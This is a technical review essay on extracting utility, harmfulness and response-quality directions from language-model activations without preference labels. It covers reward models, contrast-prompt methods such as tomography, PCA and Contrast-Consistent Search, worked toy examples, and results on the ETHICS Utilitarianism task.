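# Reading utility and harmfulness directions from language model activations without preference labels

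## Activations, directions and preference labels

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A weighted sum of these numbers is often enough to estimate some properties of the text, such as whether a situation is pleasant, a request is harmful or an answer is good. The weights define a direction, and the sum is a score for the property.

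The standard way to score the quality of a response is to pay people to choose the better of two responses, then train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. A direction that worked without these comparisons would give the same kind of score more cheaply. Simple arithmetic shows that the two methods are more similar than they sound.

### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a starting vector for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention brings information from earlier positions into the current one, a small network transforms the result, and the layer adds its output to the vector that came in. An activation is the vector for one token after one layer. Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from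 Meta, has 16 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers. A 100-token prompt therefore yields 1,600 activations, and anyone reading a property from them has to choose which to use.

The activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text, so most methods read that one. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) use the last token by default in *Representation Engineering*. When they compared token positions on a task about how pleasant situations are, accuracy was high at the last token in the middle and later layers, and at the token for the word "happiness" in the prompt in the middle layers.

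After the final layer, the model predicts the next token by taking the dot product of the last activation with one stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The results are called logits, and a token with a larger logit is more likely to come next.

### Directions and projection scores

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an activation as a point with a position along thousands of directions at once, many of which correspond to features of the input. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the activation as a sum, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept present in the text. Suppose one of these vectors represents pleasantness and is longer for more pleasant text. The dot product of the activation with a fixed vector in the same direction then measures how pleasant the text is, with some interference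 from any other concept vector that is not at right angles to it.

Take a toy network whose activations have only three numbers. Text A produces h_A = (2, −1, 3) and text B produces h_B = (1, 4, −0.5). Let the direction be v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. The projection scores are

v·h_A = 0.6×2 + 0×(−1) + 0.8×3 = 3.6

v·h_B = 0.6×1 + 0×4 + 0.8×(−0.5) = 0.2

and A lies further along v. The second number plays no part, however large it grows, because v gives it no weight. Reversing v flips both signs and with them the order, so something outside the arithmetic has to settle which end is the good one. Zero has no special meaning either.

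Whether a given property varies along a direction has to be tested, and the results so far are mixed. In the classic example, some older models give a vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" that is close to "man" minus "woman". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one set of word vectors, GloVe, solved 75% of such analogies on an early test but fewer than 30% on a larger one. They distinguish a strong claim, that networks represent every feature they use as a direction, from a weak one, that networks represent some features this way. The strong claim has clear counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which transformers lay out in a circle. Many examples support the weak claim, but success with one feature in one model gives little assurance about other features or models. They argue that a statement about a direction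 has a definite meaning only when it specifies the model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset.

How a feature is defined can greatly affect how accurately a linear classifier reads it. One experiment in the survey used a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to its activations were only 62–75% accurate at identifying whether a square held a black or a white stone. Accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers instead asked whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Something similar could easily happen with "pleasant" or "harmful", where the network may represent a related property clearly and the intended one only roughly. Zou and colleagues also caution that a score that tracks a property is evidence of correlation, and that showing the network uses what the direction reads requires intervening on the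 activations.

### Preference labels and the reward model

A preference label is a human judgement that one response is better than another. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia describe a collection of these labels in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Each annotator saw a conversation and two candidate replies, chose a number from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and justified the choice in a sentence or two. More than 6,400 annotators took part, with three to five judging each sample, and the published set has 40,476 samples. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a preferred response only has to be judged better than the alternative, and that both may be wrong.

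To get from choices to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It gives each item a hidden strength p > 0 and assumes that a judge picks a over b with probability p_a / (p_a + p_b). Write each strength as p = eʳ and divide top and bottom by the first term, and the probability becomes

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores counts. If the toy scores of 3.6 and 0.2 were rewards, the model would predict that people prefer A about 97% of the time.

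The reward itself usually comes from a language model with its output stage removed. In its place goes a single linear map, the scalar head, which takes the last layer's activation h at the last token and returns

r = w·h + b.

This is a projection score plus a constant, and the constant cancels in every comparison. So w is a direction in activation space, and the preference labels determine it. Training lowers the loss −log σ(r(a) − r(b)) over all labeled pairs, where a is the option people preferred and b is the other. The toy pair would add about 0.03 to this loss if the annotator had chosen A and 3.4 if they had chosen B.

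Each gradient step on this loss moves w in the direction of h(a) − h(b), where a is the preferred response and b is the other. The size of the step is proportional to the probability that the reward model assigns to the wrong choice. If the network that produces the activations stays fixed, the label only determines which activation is subtracted from which.

In practice, the network's weights also change during training. *CRISP* (2026), which trains reward models for cultural propriety on backbones of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, starts from a random w and updates it along with every weight in the backbone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the same architecture, a pretrained model plus a linear projection, as typical. Training on preference labels thus both chooses the direction and rearranges the activations so that a good direction exists. *OR Else* (2026)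 instead freezes a Llama-3.2-1B backbone and trains only a head of about a million parameters on 8,000 preference pairs, but the head includes a non-linear layer, so it does not amount to a single direction.

A label-free method keeps the network fixed and looks for a direction w in its activations, for instance by taking the differences between activations on paired prompts. If the network does not already represent the property along a single direction, no choice of w will recover it.

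Reward models are trained only to compare two responses to the same prompt, so their scores may include an arbitrary amount that depends on the prompt, as Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*. In practice, scores are more regular than this requires. With one reward model, a linear predictor given only the prompt explained between 46% and 59% of the variation in the average reward that five language models received. But the training formula does not guarantee this regularity, which is needed to rank situations described in separate prompts.

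### The case for doing without labels

The most obvious reason to avoid preference labels is their cost. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for human preference data costs about $500,000, with weekly batches delivered over some six weeks, and expects buyers to discard a good part of the early batches. But developers can also get cheap labels by prompting a language model to compare responses, which weakens the cost argument for using a direction instead. Several public datasets already rely on GPT-4 for this, although it favours its own responses.

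Label noise varies widely between datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of labels are unreliable in HH-RLHF, an early and widely used Anthropic dataset, and 48% in SHP, which draws on online forums. Its estimate for HelpSteer, an earlier Nvidia dataset with stricter quality control, is below 4%. Careful collection evidently helps, though some of the improvement comes from discarding data on which annotators disagreed. Wang and colleagues report a Cohen's κ of 0.89 for HelpSteer3 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) after removing outlying annotations and the samples with the most disagreement.

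Those discarded samples may be the ones that matter for questions of value. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotators have no settled opinion on such questions and form one on the spot. In their experiments on two datasets, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. Some biases also remain after averaging. Lambert lists preferences for flattery, length, certain formatting, and responses that open well. Zou and colleagues count freedom from annotation bias among the advantages of unlabelled text, particularly for extracting concepts on which a model surpasses people. Researchers can extract a direction without preference labels, but they still need human judgements to test whether it works, and inconsistent judgements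 make that test less precise.

The more ambitious motive is to read something that the model's output does not show. Zou and colleagues tried this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. LLaMA-2-Chat-70B got 29.9% right under the standard method, which takes the answer the model rates most likely. A truthfulness direction from the same model reached 69.8% with the better sets of examples, using labels only to fix the sign and the layer. But prompting the model to say in words how truthful each answer was got 59.2% right, which closes most of the gap without access to activations. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the direction and the prompt performed about equally well.

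Stronger evidence comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of some 1,700 factual questions and measured how often each scoring method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. A linear classifier on the activations beat every score based on output probabilities. The average relative improvement was 40%, but it was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

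Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) report less encouraging results for probes in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* When asked whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES every time. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, meaning that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scored above a randomly chosen invalid one 96% of the time. However, the gap between the model's own logits for YES and NO already ranked the conclusions with an AUC of 0.89, so the probe revealed less hidden knowledge than its score suggests. The model always answered YES only because every gap fell on the same side of the threshold. The gap is itself a projection score, along the difference between the stored vectors for the two words. At 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over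 the logit gap shrank to 0.008. Villuri and colleagues also found that when models write their own answers, as in Gekhman and colleagues' design, ten features of the visible answer text could match or beat probes on activations.

Threshold errors cannot explain Gekhman and colleagues' result, because they also compared rankings, and their output-based scores included the probability that the model calls an answer true. So at least some models probably do encode information that doesn't show in their output. But both teams trained their probes on correctness labels and tested facts or logic. Their results don't establish whether a model also has hidden judgements about what is pleasant, harmful or good. A direction proposed as a way to read such judgements should first outperform the logits.

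### What to read, and what to ask of it

Researchers have tried to read three different properties from activations. A utility direction orders described situations by how pleasant they are for the person in them, so winning a scholarship ranks above missing a train, which ranks above losing a leg. A harmfulness direction separates harmful requests or responses from harmless ones, such as a question about poisoning a neighbour from a question about which mushrooms to avoid. Response quality, which reward models score, is how well an answer serves its prompt. These properties don't always go together, since a successful burglary is pleasant for the burglar but harmful, and a flat refusal is harmless but unhelpful.

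*Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers on the final activations of existing reward models. For two of these models, the classifiers scored 71.7% and 71.1% at separating helpful from unhelpful responses, but 54.5% and 90.9% at separating harmless from harmful ones. Success at reading one property from a model's activations is therefore poor evidence of success at reading another.

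Each reading must pass the same three tests. It must rank texts correctly, which is usually measured by how often the better of two texts gets the higher score, where guessing gives 50%. It must encode the intended value, which a good ranking doesn't establish, because length or cheerful vocabulary may accompany the better text throughout a test set. It must also remain accurate when used as a training target. A developer who trains a model to raise the score will get whatever texts score highest, including those on which the score and the value disagree. Reward models already deteriorate in this way, and a direction found without labels has no obvious protection against it.

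## Extracting a direction from contrast prompts

Zou and colleagues call their extraction method linear artificial tomography, by analogy with brain scanning. A researcher feeds a network texts that differ in some property, records the activations, and fits a direction along which they differ. The method typically needs no more than a few hundred prompts. The hard part is choosing prompts that bring out the property in the activations.

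### Linear artificial tomography

The scan starts with a template that names the property, X. The general template begins with "Consider the amount of X in the following", followed by the text, and ends with the unfinished sentence "The amount of X is". For utility, the ending is "The happiness of the scenario is".

The prompt stops mid-sentence so that the next word should be an amount, and the activation at "is" should then contain whatever the network has computed about that amount. If the prompt were only a story about a missed train, the last activation might mostly reflect how the story is likely to continue. Encoder models, an older type that processes text in both directions and doesn't continue it, get the template without the unfinished sentence.

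Some properties, such as honesty, belong to a model's behaviour rather than to a text. Zou and colleagues gave a chat model the same true statement twice, once with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. The prompts are otherwise identical, so any difference between the activations comes from the instruction.

Next, the researcher runs the prompts and keeps an activation from each, at one layer and one token. This is usually the last token, but for encoders it is the token that names the concept. For behaviour, the researcher keeps an activation after every token of the response, so a 40-token response yields 40 pairs.

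The choice of token affects how easily a prompt can mislead the reading. Zou and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence in which the user guesses at the answer. On the utility task, the smallest LLaMA-2-Chat model lost 14.4% of its accuracy at the last token but only 2.4% at the word "happiness". Even neighbouring tokens can give quite different results. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the largest model lost 22.5% at the last token, 14.4% at the fragment "ful" in "truthfulness", and 28.6% at the next fragment, "ness".

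The last step turns the recorded activations into one direction. By default, Zou and colleagues pair the texts at random, subtract one activation in each pair from the other, normalise the differences, and take their first principal component as the reading vector. Subtraction removes what the two prompts share, such as the template's wording. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough. To score a new text, the researcher puts it in the same template, applies the same normalisation to its activation, and takes the dot product with the reading vector.

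### Five estimators

Zou and colleagues compare five ways of fitting the direction, including PCA. In the table, h is an activation, dᵢ is the difference for pair i, and d̄ is the average difference.

| Estimator | Direction | Labels for the direction | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym difference | h("Love") − h("Hate") | None | Follows from the words |
| PCA on paired differences | The unit vector v that maximises Σᵢ (v·(dᵢ − d̄))² | None | Unknown |
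| Two-cluster K-means | m₁ − m₂, where the centres m₁ and m₂ minimise Σᵢ min(‖hᵢ − m₁‖², ‖hᵢ − m₂‖²) | None | Unknown |
| Difference in means | Average h of the high texts − average h of the low texts | High or low for each text | Follows from the labels |
| Logistic regression | The w that minimises Σᵢ −log σ(yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b)), with yᵢ = 1 for high texts and −1 for low ones | High or low for each text | Follows from the labels |

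The antonym difference needs only two words, and its sign is known because the researcher knows which word is pleasant. But "Love" and "Hate" differ in many ways besides pleasantness, and a single subtraction can't average out these other differences. PCA and K-means use many texts instead. PCA finds the line along which the differences vary most, whereas K-means splits the activations into two groups and uses the line between their centres.

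Logistic regression is the most heavily supervised of the five methods. Fitting it to paired differences with preference labels produces a reward model with a frozen network.

A difference in means requires annotation only for some prompts. Someone has to label scenarios as pleasant or unpleasant before averaging their activations. With the honesty prompts, the researcher already knows which instruction each activation followed, so they don't need to annotate anything.

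When the groups are known in this way, PCA can discard the signal because it subtracts the average difference before looking for variance. Suppose that subtracting dishonest activations from honest ones gives (5,1), (5,−1), (5,1) and (5,−1). The average is (5,0), and subtracting it leaves only ±1 on the second axis, so PCA returns noise instead of the honesty direction. Zou and colleagues avoid this by reversing the sign of every other difference, which gives (5,1), (−5,1), (5,1) and (−5,1). The average is now (0,1), and subtracting it leaves ±5 on the first axis.

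Zou and colleagues compared the five estimators by using each to extract a utility direction from LLaMA-2-Chat-13B and running three tests on it. First, they measured how accurately the direction ranked new scenarios. Second, they added it to or subtracted it from the activations while the model completed 250 half-finished scenarios, and used a sentiment classifier to check whether the completions became more or less pleasant. Finally, they removed the direction from the activations and measured how much accuracy fell.

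Logistic regression ranked the scenarios most accurately, but adding its direction hardly changed the completions. The antonym difference ranked the scenarios well and adding it changed the completions, but removing it caused no noticeable loss. PCA and K-means had clear effects in all three tests, and the difference in means did best overall. So the most accurate direction for reading a property may have little to do with how the network uses that property. The comparison covers only one concept in one model, and a sentiment classifier is a rough measure of pleasantness, but the results are a reason to consider unsupervised estimators even where labels would improve accuracy somewhat.

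### Contrast-Consistent Search

PCA relies on the property being the largest source of variation. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses a more specific, logical property of truth, which is that "Yes" and "No" can't both be right answers to a clear question. Its method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), searches for a direction whose readings satisfy that rule.

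For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", the researcher writes one prompt that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No". The activations h⁺ and h⁻ of this contrast pair differ for two reasons. One prompt ends in a different word from the other, and one is true while the other is false. The difference in wording is the same for every question, so the researcher removes it by centring the two sets separately:

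h̃⁺ = h⁺ − μ⁺ and h̃⁻ = h⁻ − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the average activation of all the "Yes" prompts and μ⁻ that of all the "No" prompts. A linear probe then converts each centred activation into a probability that the prompt is true, p = σ(θ·h̃ + b). Training adjusts θ and b to lower the sum of two losses, averaged over the pairs:

L_consistency = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

L_confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. This includes a useless probe that returns 0.5 for everything, but that probe has a confidence loss of 0.25. A probe that returns 0 for everything has no confidence loss, but its consistency loss is 1. A probe that gives p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.1 has a total loss of only 0.01. Neither formula contains the correct answer, so training needs no labels.

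Reversing the signs of θ and b changes these probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9 and leaves the loss at 0.01. CCS therefore separates the prompts into two groups without establishing which group is true. Burns and colleagues avoid this problem in their evaluation by reporting the accuracy of whichever labelling scores higher on the test set. This slightly overstates the accuracy of weak probes. On 400 test questions, the size of most of their test sets, random guessing would average 52% under this rule.

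One could in principle determine the sign from the model itself. If two statements fall in different groups, one is true and the other is false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement and joining them with "or" makes a true one. Burns and colleagues suggest checking which group these compounds fall into. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, by Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, uses conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. This rule has no equally obvious counterpart for goodness, because joining a good response to a bad one doesn't produce a response of known quality.

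Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, topic labels and common-sense questions. Averaged over five models, it was 71.2% accurate. Picking the answer the model rated more likely, after correcting for any general bias towards one answer, was 67.2% accurate. Logistic regression on the same activations, trained with the correct answers, reached 83.7%. CCS thus passes the basic test of beating the model's output, but it is much less accurate than a direction trained with labels.

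The shortfall was larger for GPT-J, where CCS reached 61.7% and logistic regression 78.1%. GPT-J is the only one of these models that generates text by next-token prediction alone, as current assistants do. Bashkansky and colleagues also describe CCS's performance on such models as poor. The research group EleutherAI warns that results vary a great deal between runs, datasets and models, so finding a good probe can take many attempts. Burns and colleagues train ten probes from random starting points and keep the one with the lowest loss, a choice that requires no labels.

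To separate the direction from the model's output more clearly, Burns and colleagues put a series of absurdly wrong answers before each question. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's output fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, since a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model imitated the wrong answers while still representing the right ones.

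The contrast pairs may matter more than the logical losses. Burns and colleagues also tried using the first principal component of the differences h̃⁺ − h̃⁻, which reached 70.1%, barely below CCS. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024) uses PCA instead of CCS because PCA is simpler and performs about as well.

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, extend contrast pairs from truth to quality. Each prompt shows the model two texts and ends by stating that the better one, by a named standard, is Choice 1 or Choice 2. The two prompts in a pair differ only in that number. After centring, the first principal component of the differences in activations serves as an answer direction, which indicates the choice the model represents as correct.

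### Why tomography scored higher

Zou and colleagues report that tomography was much more accurate than CCS. On six tasks with right and wrong answers, such as choosing the plausible ending of a story, tomography averaged 82% and CCS 69%. The gap ranged from 2 percentage points on QNLI, which tests whether a sentence answers a question, to 29 on COPA, which tests causal reasoning. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, tomography scored 70% and CCS scored 52%, close to chance.

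This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the estimator, because the prompts and token positions also differed. Zou and colleagues took the CCS results from the earlier paper, where Burns and colleagues used about nine prompts per dataset and read activations from the last token in the last layer. The tomography templates named the relevant concept, such as "plausible reasoning", and Zou and colleagues read activations from that concept's token.

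Results from the same model, a version of the encoder DeBERTa, suggest that these differences account for much of the gap. When Burns and colleagues replaced CCS with PCA but kept their own prompts, DeBERTa's average over the ten datasets fell from 78.5% to 77.0%. The switch to PCA is therefore unlikely to explain a 13-point gain, so the template, the token and the pairing are more likely causes. Running both estimators on the same activations from the new templates would test this directly.

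### A worked example

Take four contrast pairs in a toy network with two numbers per activation. Subtracting the second activation from the first in each pair gives

(3,2), (−1,2), (4,2), (−2,2).

The second number is always 2 and reflects the fixed difference in wording. The first number varies with quality. Suppose the first answer is better in pairs 1 and 3, and the second is better in pairs 2 and 4.

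The average difference is (1,2). Subtracting it from each pair leaves

(2,0), (−2,0), (3,0), (−3,0).

All the remaining variation lies on the first axis, where the variance is (4 + 4 + 9 + 9)/4 = 6.5. PCA returns this axis as either (1,0) or (−1,0). One sign gives scores of 2, −2, 3 and −3, which put all four pairs on the correct side of zero. The other reverses the sign of every score and gets all four pairs wrong. Both directions explain the same variance, but one reliably labelled pair would be enough to choose between them.

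Centring removes the effect of the wording. Without it, the direction with the largest average squared score would be about (0.91, 0.41), which mixes quality with wording. Pair 2 would then score −0.08, so close to zero that a little noise could change its sign.

Now add a third number that responds to something irrelevant, such as how much longer one response is than the other. Let its centred values be 4, 4, −4 and −4. The four centred differences become

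(2,0,4), (−2,0,4), (3,0,−4), (−3,0,−4).

Length has a variance of 16 and quality still has 6.5. The two are uncorrelated in this set, so the first principal component is the length axis, (0,0,1) or its reverse. Its scores have the signs +, +, −, −, while the quality scores have +, −, +, −. The signs agree on pairs 1 and 4 and disagree on pairs 2 and 3. Reversing the direction swaps which pairs it gets right, so its accuracy is 50% either way. The quality axis is the second principal component, but nothing in the unlabelled data identifies it as the one the researcher wanted.

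Changing the estimator or the scaling doesn't necessarily help. K-means also groups these four points by length. Scaling each difference to unit norm still leaves more variance along length (0.72) than along quality (0.28). With labels, we can subtract the average of pairs 2 and 4 from the average of pairs 1 and 3, which gives (5,0,0), a vector exactly along quality.

Better pairing can also reduce the problem. Response length easily affects the difference between the two halves of a pair when they contain different responses. In the prompts that Maiya and colleagues use, both halves contain the same two responses, so most of the direct effect of length cancels in the subtraction. If the model favours longer responses when judging, that bias would still affect the difference. Maiya and colleagues expect that in most cases the model's judgement will be the most prominent feature left after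 centring, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) cautions that it may not be.

### The human input that remains

Zou and colleagues describe their default procedure as unsupervised, and it finds the axis without a label for each text. But people still influence what the direction measures, first by choosing the texts. Freire and colleagues list this choice as a form of supervision. They extracted utility directions from part of ETHICS, a collection of everyday moral scenarios. Crowdworkers wrote the scenarios and ranked them by pleasantness, and a second group ranked them again to filter out sets with substantial disagreement. The sentences in one pair are identical except that one describes eating a sour apple and the other a laundry detergent capsule. Pleasantness varies strongly in the collection because people built it that way, so a researcher who runs PCA on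 the texts without using the rankings still benefits from their work.

Extracting a direction can require little human input. Zou and colleagues extracted one of their truthfulness directions from five examples that a chat model generated when asked for answers of varying truthfulness. This direction did at least as well as one extracted from 50 ARC questions. Someone still had to name the property in the request to the model.

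In a small set of examples, an irrelevant feature can dominate by chance, as length did in the toy example. Zou and colleagues observe that a small fraction of their runs fall well below the average for this reason. When they repeatedly drew ARC examples at random, the 13-billion-parameter model's direction averaged 49.6% accuracy on TruthfulQA, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points.

The share of pairs in which the first answer is right, q, also matters. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that each answer was correct equally often, which required labels. Suppose the quality difference is a when the first answer is right and −a when the second is. After centring, quality contributes a variance of 4q(1 − q)a², which is a² when q is 0.5 but only 0.36a² when q is 0.9. With unlabelled questions, an uneven mix could therefore let another feature contribute more variance than quality.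 In comparisons between two responses, the researcher can restore the balance by putting them in random order.

Researchers can also shape the result by choosing how to pair the texts. If the two texts in a pair are independent random draws, subtracting one from the other doubles the variance of every property. The properties' ranking by variance stays the same, so random pairing has no systematic advantage over running PCA on the individual activations. Pairing makes PCA more likely to find the intended direction when the two texts share their irrelevant features or differ strongly in the relevant one. Zou and colleagues found random pairs good enough for many concepts. For power, they used a dataset's labelled rankings to pair scenarios with large differences in power, and obtained reading vectors that generalised better.

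Freire and colleagues compared the two approaches on their utility scenarios. Write H(S) for the activation that a scenario S produces in the template, and P for normalisation followed by projection onto the principal components. The classifier that compares scenarios S and T then receives either

P(H(S)) − P(H(T)) or P(H(S) − H(T)).

The first version fits PCA to individual scenarios, while the second fits it to the differences within the dataset's own pairs. The paired version did slightly better on average, but the gain varied between model families, so the results support only a low-confidence conclusion in its favour.

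The wording of the template is also a human choice. When Zou and colleagues presented the utility scenarios to LLaMA-2-Chat-13B without a template, accuracy fell sharply. The template directs the network to a particular concept, so asking about "happiness" could yield a different direction from asking about "benefit" or "satisfaction".

Not every model needs added words, however. One of Freire and colleagues' best results from a single principal component came from the scenarios alone. They used OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which is built to represent a whole text as one vector, and this may explain why it didn't need an unfinished sentence. Across their five templates, accuracy varied more when they used fewer principal components. A direction uses only one component, so it is especially sensitive to the wording.

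Researchers usually still use labels to choose the direction's sign, as Zou and colleagues did in their TruthfulQA tests. Freire and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the principal components, which sets only the sign and a threshold when there is a single component. With 300 components, the most they used, the labels determine how much weight each component gets, and the method becomes an ordinary supervised probe in a lower-dimensional space.

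Choosing the sign takes few labelled pairs. If a direction ranks 70% of pairs correctly once its sign is right, a majority vote over 5 labelled pairs picks that sign 84% of the time, and a vote over 25 picks it 98% of the time. Each new direction needs its own check, though. Maiya and colleagues extracted unsupervised directions from six datasets and found that most were very similar, except that some pointed the opposite way.

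In experiments by Maiya and colleagues, the last layer was a safe choice that needed no labels. They fitted probes at every layer of several models and compared them with human judgements of chatbot answers. Supervised probes improved smoothly from layer to layer and levelled off about halfway through the network. Unsupervised probes stayed close to chance and then jumped from an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances two kinds of error) of roughly 0.5 to as much as 0.8. Within a model family, the jump came earlier in larger models. A supervised probe can use a feature as soon as it exists, whereas PCA finds it only once it outweighs all the others.

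That rule doesn't hold everywhere. On TruthfulQA, Zou and colleagues used six labelled examples to choose a layer. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction at that layer scored 54.2%, while the best layer, which they could identify only from the test results, scored 64.2%. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap was only 1.2 points. Anyone comparing published accuracies should therefore check whether the researchers fixed the layer in advance or picked the best one afterwards.

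The least visible human input is in the reading model itself. Every model in the experiments of Maiya and colleagues had gone through post-training, usually instruction tuning and some form of learning from preferences. Extracting a direction from such a model requires no new preference labels, but labels used in post-training may have created or strengthened the feature the direction reads. The claim that a method works without preference labels therefore applies to the extraction, not to the whole system.

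Zou and colleagues used ARC questions to extract truthfulness directions from the base and chat versions of LLaMA-2-7B, then tested them on TruthfulQA. The base model had only learned to predict text, while the chat model had also gone through post-training. The chat model's directions worked in almost all of the middle and later layers, but the base model's accuracy often declined in the later ones. They tentatively suggest that concepts are less distinct in the base model's later layers. This result fits the idea that post-training makes some features easier to extract, but it covers only truthfulness in one pair of small models. The same comparison for utility and harmfulness would be more informative, because post-training on preferences is directly meant to change how a model handles harmful requests and what it presents as good.

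CCS can work on a model without preference training. Burns and colleagues applied it to a DeBERTa model that had only learned to fill in missing words, and separated positive from negative Amazon reviews with 93.7% accuracy. Reading the model's own output in the most comparable way gave 71.6%. People still chose the reviews, wrote the prompt and named the two sentiments.

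## Directions for the utility of a described situation

Reading the utility of a described situation is harder than reading the sentiment of a product review, which usually states how its writer felt. The description may cover only what happened, and the score has to reflect how pleasant that would be. Most of the evidence comes from one test, the Utilitarianism task in the ETHICS dataset, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*.

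### The Utilitarianism task

The task requires a function U that takes one scenario and returns a number. If people judge scenario s₁ more pleasant than s₂ for the person in it, U(s₁) should be greater than U(s₂). For example, the sour apple should score higher than the detergent capsule. In one of the subtler pairs, the narrator's mother insists on getting a text message during a first date in one scenario and on coming along in the other.

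Accuracy on this task depends only on how U ranks the situations. Replacing U with 3U + 7 changes every score but no ranking, so accuracy does not measure how much better one situation is than another, or where the boundary between pleasant and unpleasant lies.

The English-speaking crowdworkers ranked the scenarios as a typical person from the United States would. Seven others then checked each set, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept it if a majority agreed with every comparison between neighbouring scenarios. The final collection has about 23,000 pairs. A pair could be included even if three of the seven rejected it, so even a careful human reader would probably disagree with some of the labels. People may find it hard to agree on pleasantness. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart of the dataset, reports a κ of 0.18 between annotators on utilitarianism, against an average of 0.61 across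 its tasks.

The task's definition of utility covers only one person's wellbeing, whereas utilitarianism as a moral theory adds up everyone's. It also treats wellbeing as pleasantness. This fits hedonism, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) defines as the theory that pleasure makes a life go well and pain makes it go badly. Someone who thinks that knowledge or achievement matters for its own sake would rank some scenarios differently. Freire and colleagues add that a single number may miss long-term effects and mixed emotions. The utility is also that of the person in the scenario, not the model. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) instead looks for a model's own preferences, and *The Pain Axis* (2026) looks for a model's representation of harm to itself.

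### What labels achieve

To set a baseline, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned several encoder models on the ranked pairs. They used the same loss used to train reward models, so the baseline amounts to a reward model for situations. BERT-large, a model from 2018, ranked 74.6% of test pairs correctly, and the much stronger ALBERT-xxlarge ranked 81.9% correctly.

Guessing would give 50%, but a labelled model that averages the word vectors in each scenario, ignoring their order, sets a more demanding baseline of 67.9%. Vocabulary alone is therefore enough to score well above chance, and a direction that scores in the low seventies might detect little more than pleasant words.

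Hendrycks and colleagues also built a Hard Test to remove such cues. They trained two small models on part of the data and, from the rest, kept the examples on which those models had the highest loss. Word averaging's accuracy fell to 42.6%, below chance, because the obvious words in the remaining pairs tend to suggest the wrong answer. BERT-large fell to 49.1%. The filter particularly disadvantaged BERT, since one of the two small models was a compressed version of it. GPT-3, which rated scenarios from 1 to 10 after seeing a few examples, fell only from 73.7% to 64.8%.

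A model that ranks most pairs correctly can still make absurd judgements about others. RoBERTa-large scored 79.5% on the ordinary test, but it gave winning $100,000 a utility of 15.2, winning $101,000 a utility of 14.9, and winning $101,101 only 11.5. A half-full cup scored 0.2 and a half-empty one −1.7. The model also gave the death of everyone on Earth a higher utility than a severe car accident. Hendrycks and colleagues found these errors in a model trained with labels, but label-free extraction would not prevent them, and a test of everyday pairs would rarely detect them.

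### One principal component

Freire and colleagues tested how much of this ranking ability a model has before fine-tuning. The first principal component of text-embedding-ada-002 ordered 73.9% of the test pairs correctly, almost matching the fine-tuned BERT-large.

The 0.7-point difference is too small to matter, because with about 4,800 test pairs, random sampling alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.6 points. But the comparison favours the direction. The embedding model is several years newer than BERT-large, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of labels. The 73.9% is also one of the best results from 14 models, five templates and two ways of running PCA, and identifying the best combination requires labelled pairs. The direction beats word averaging, which did use labels, by 6 points.

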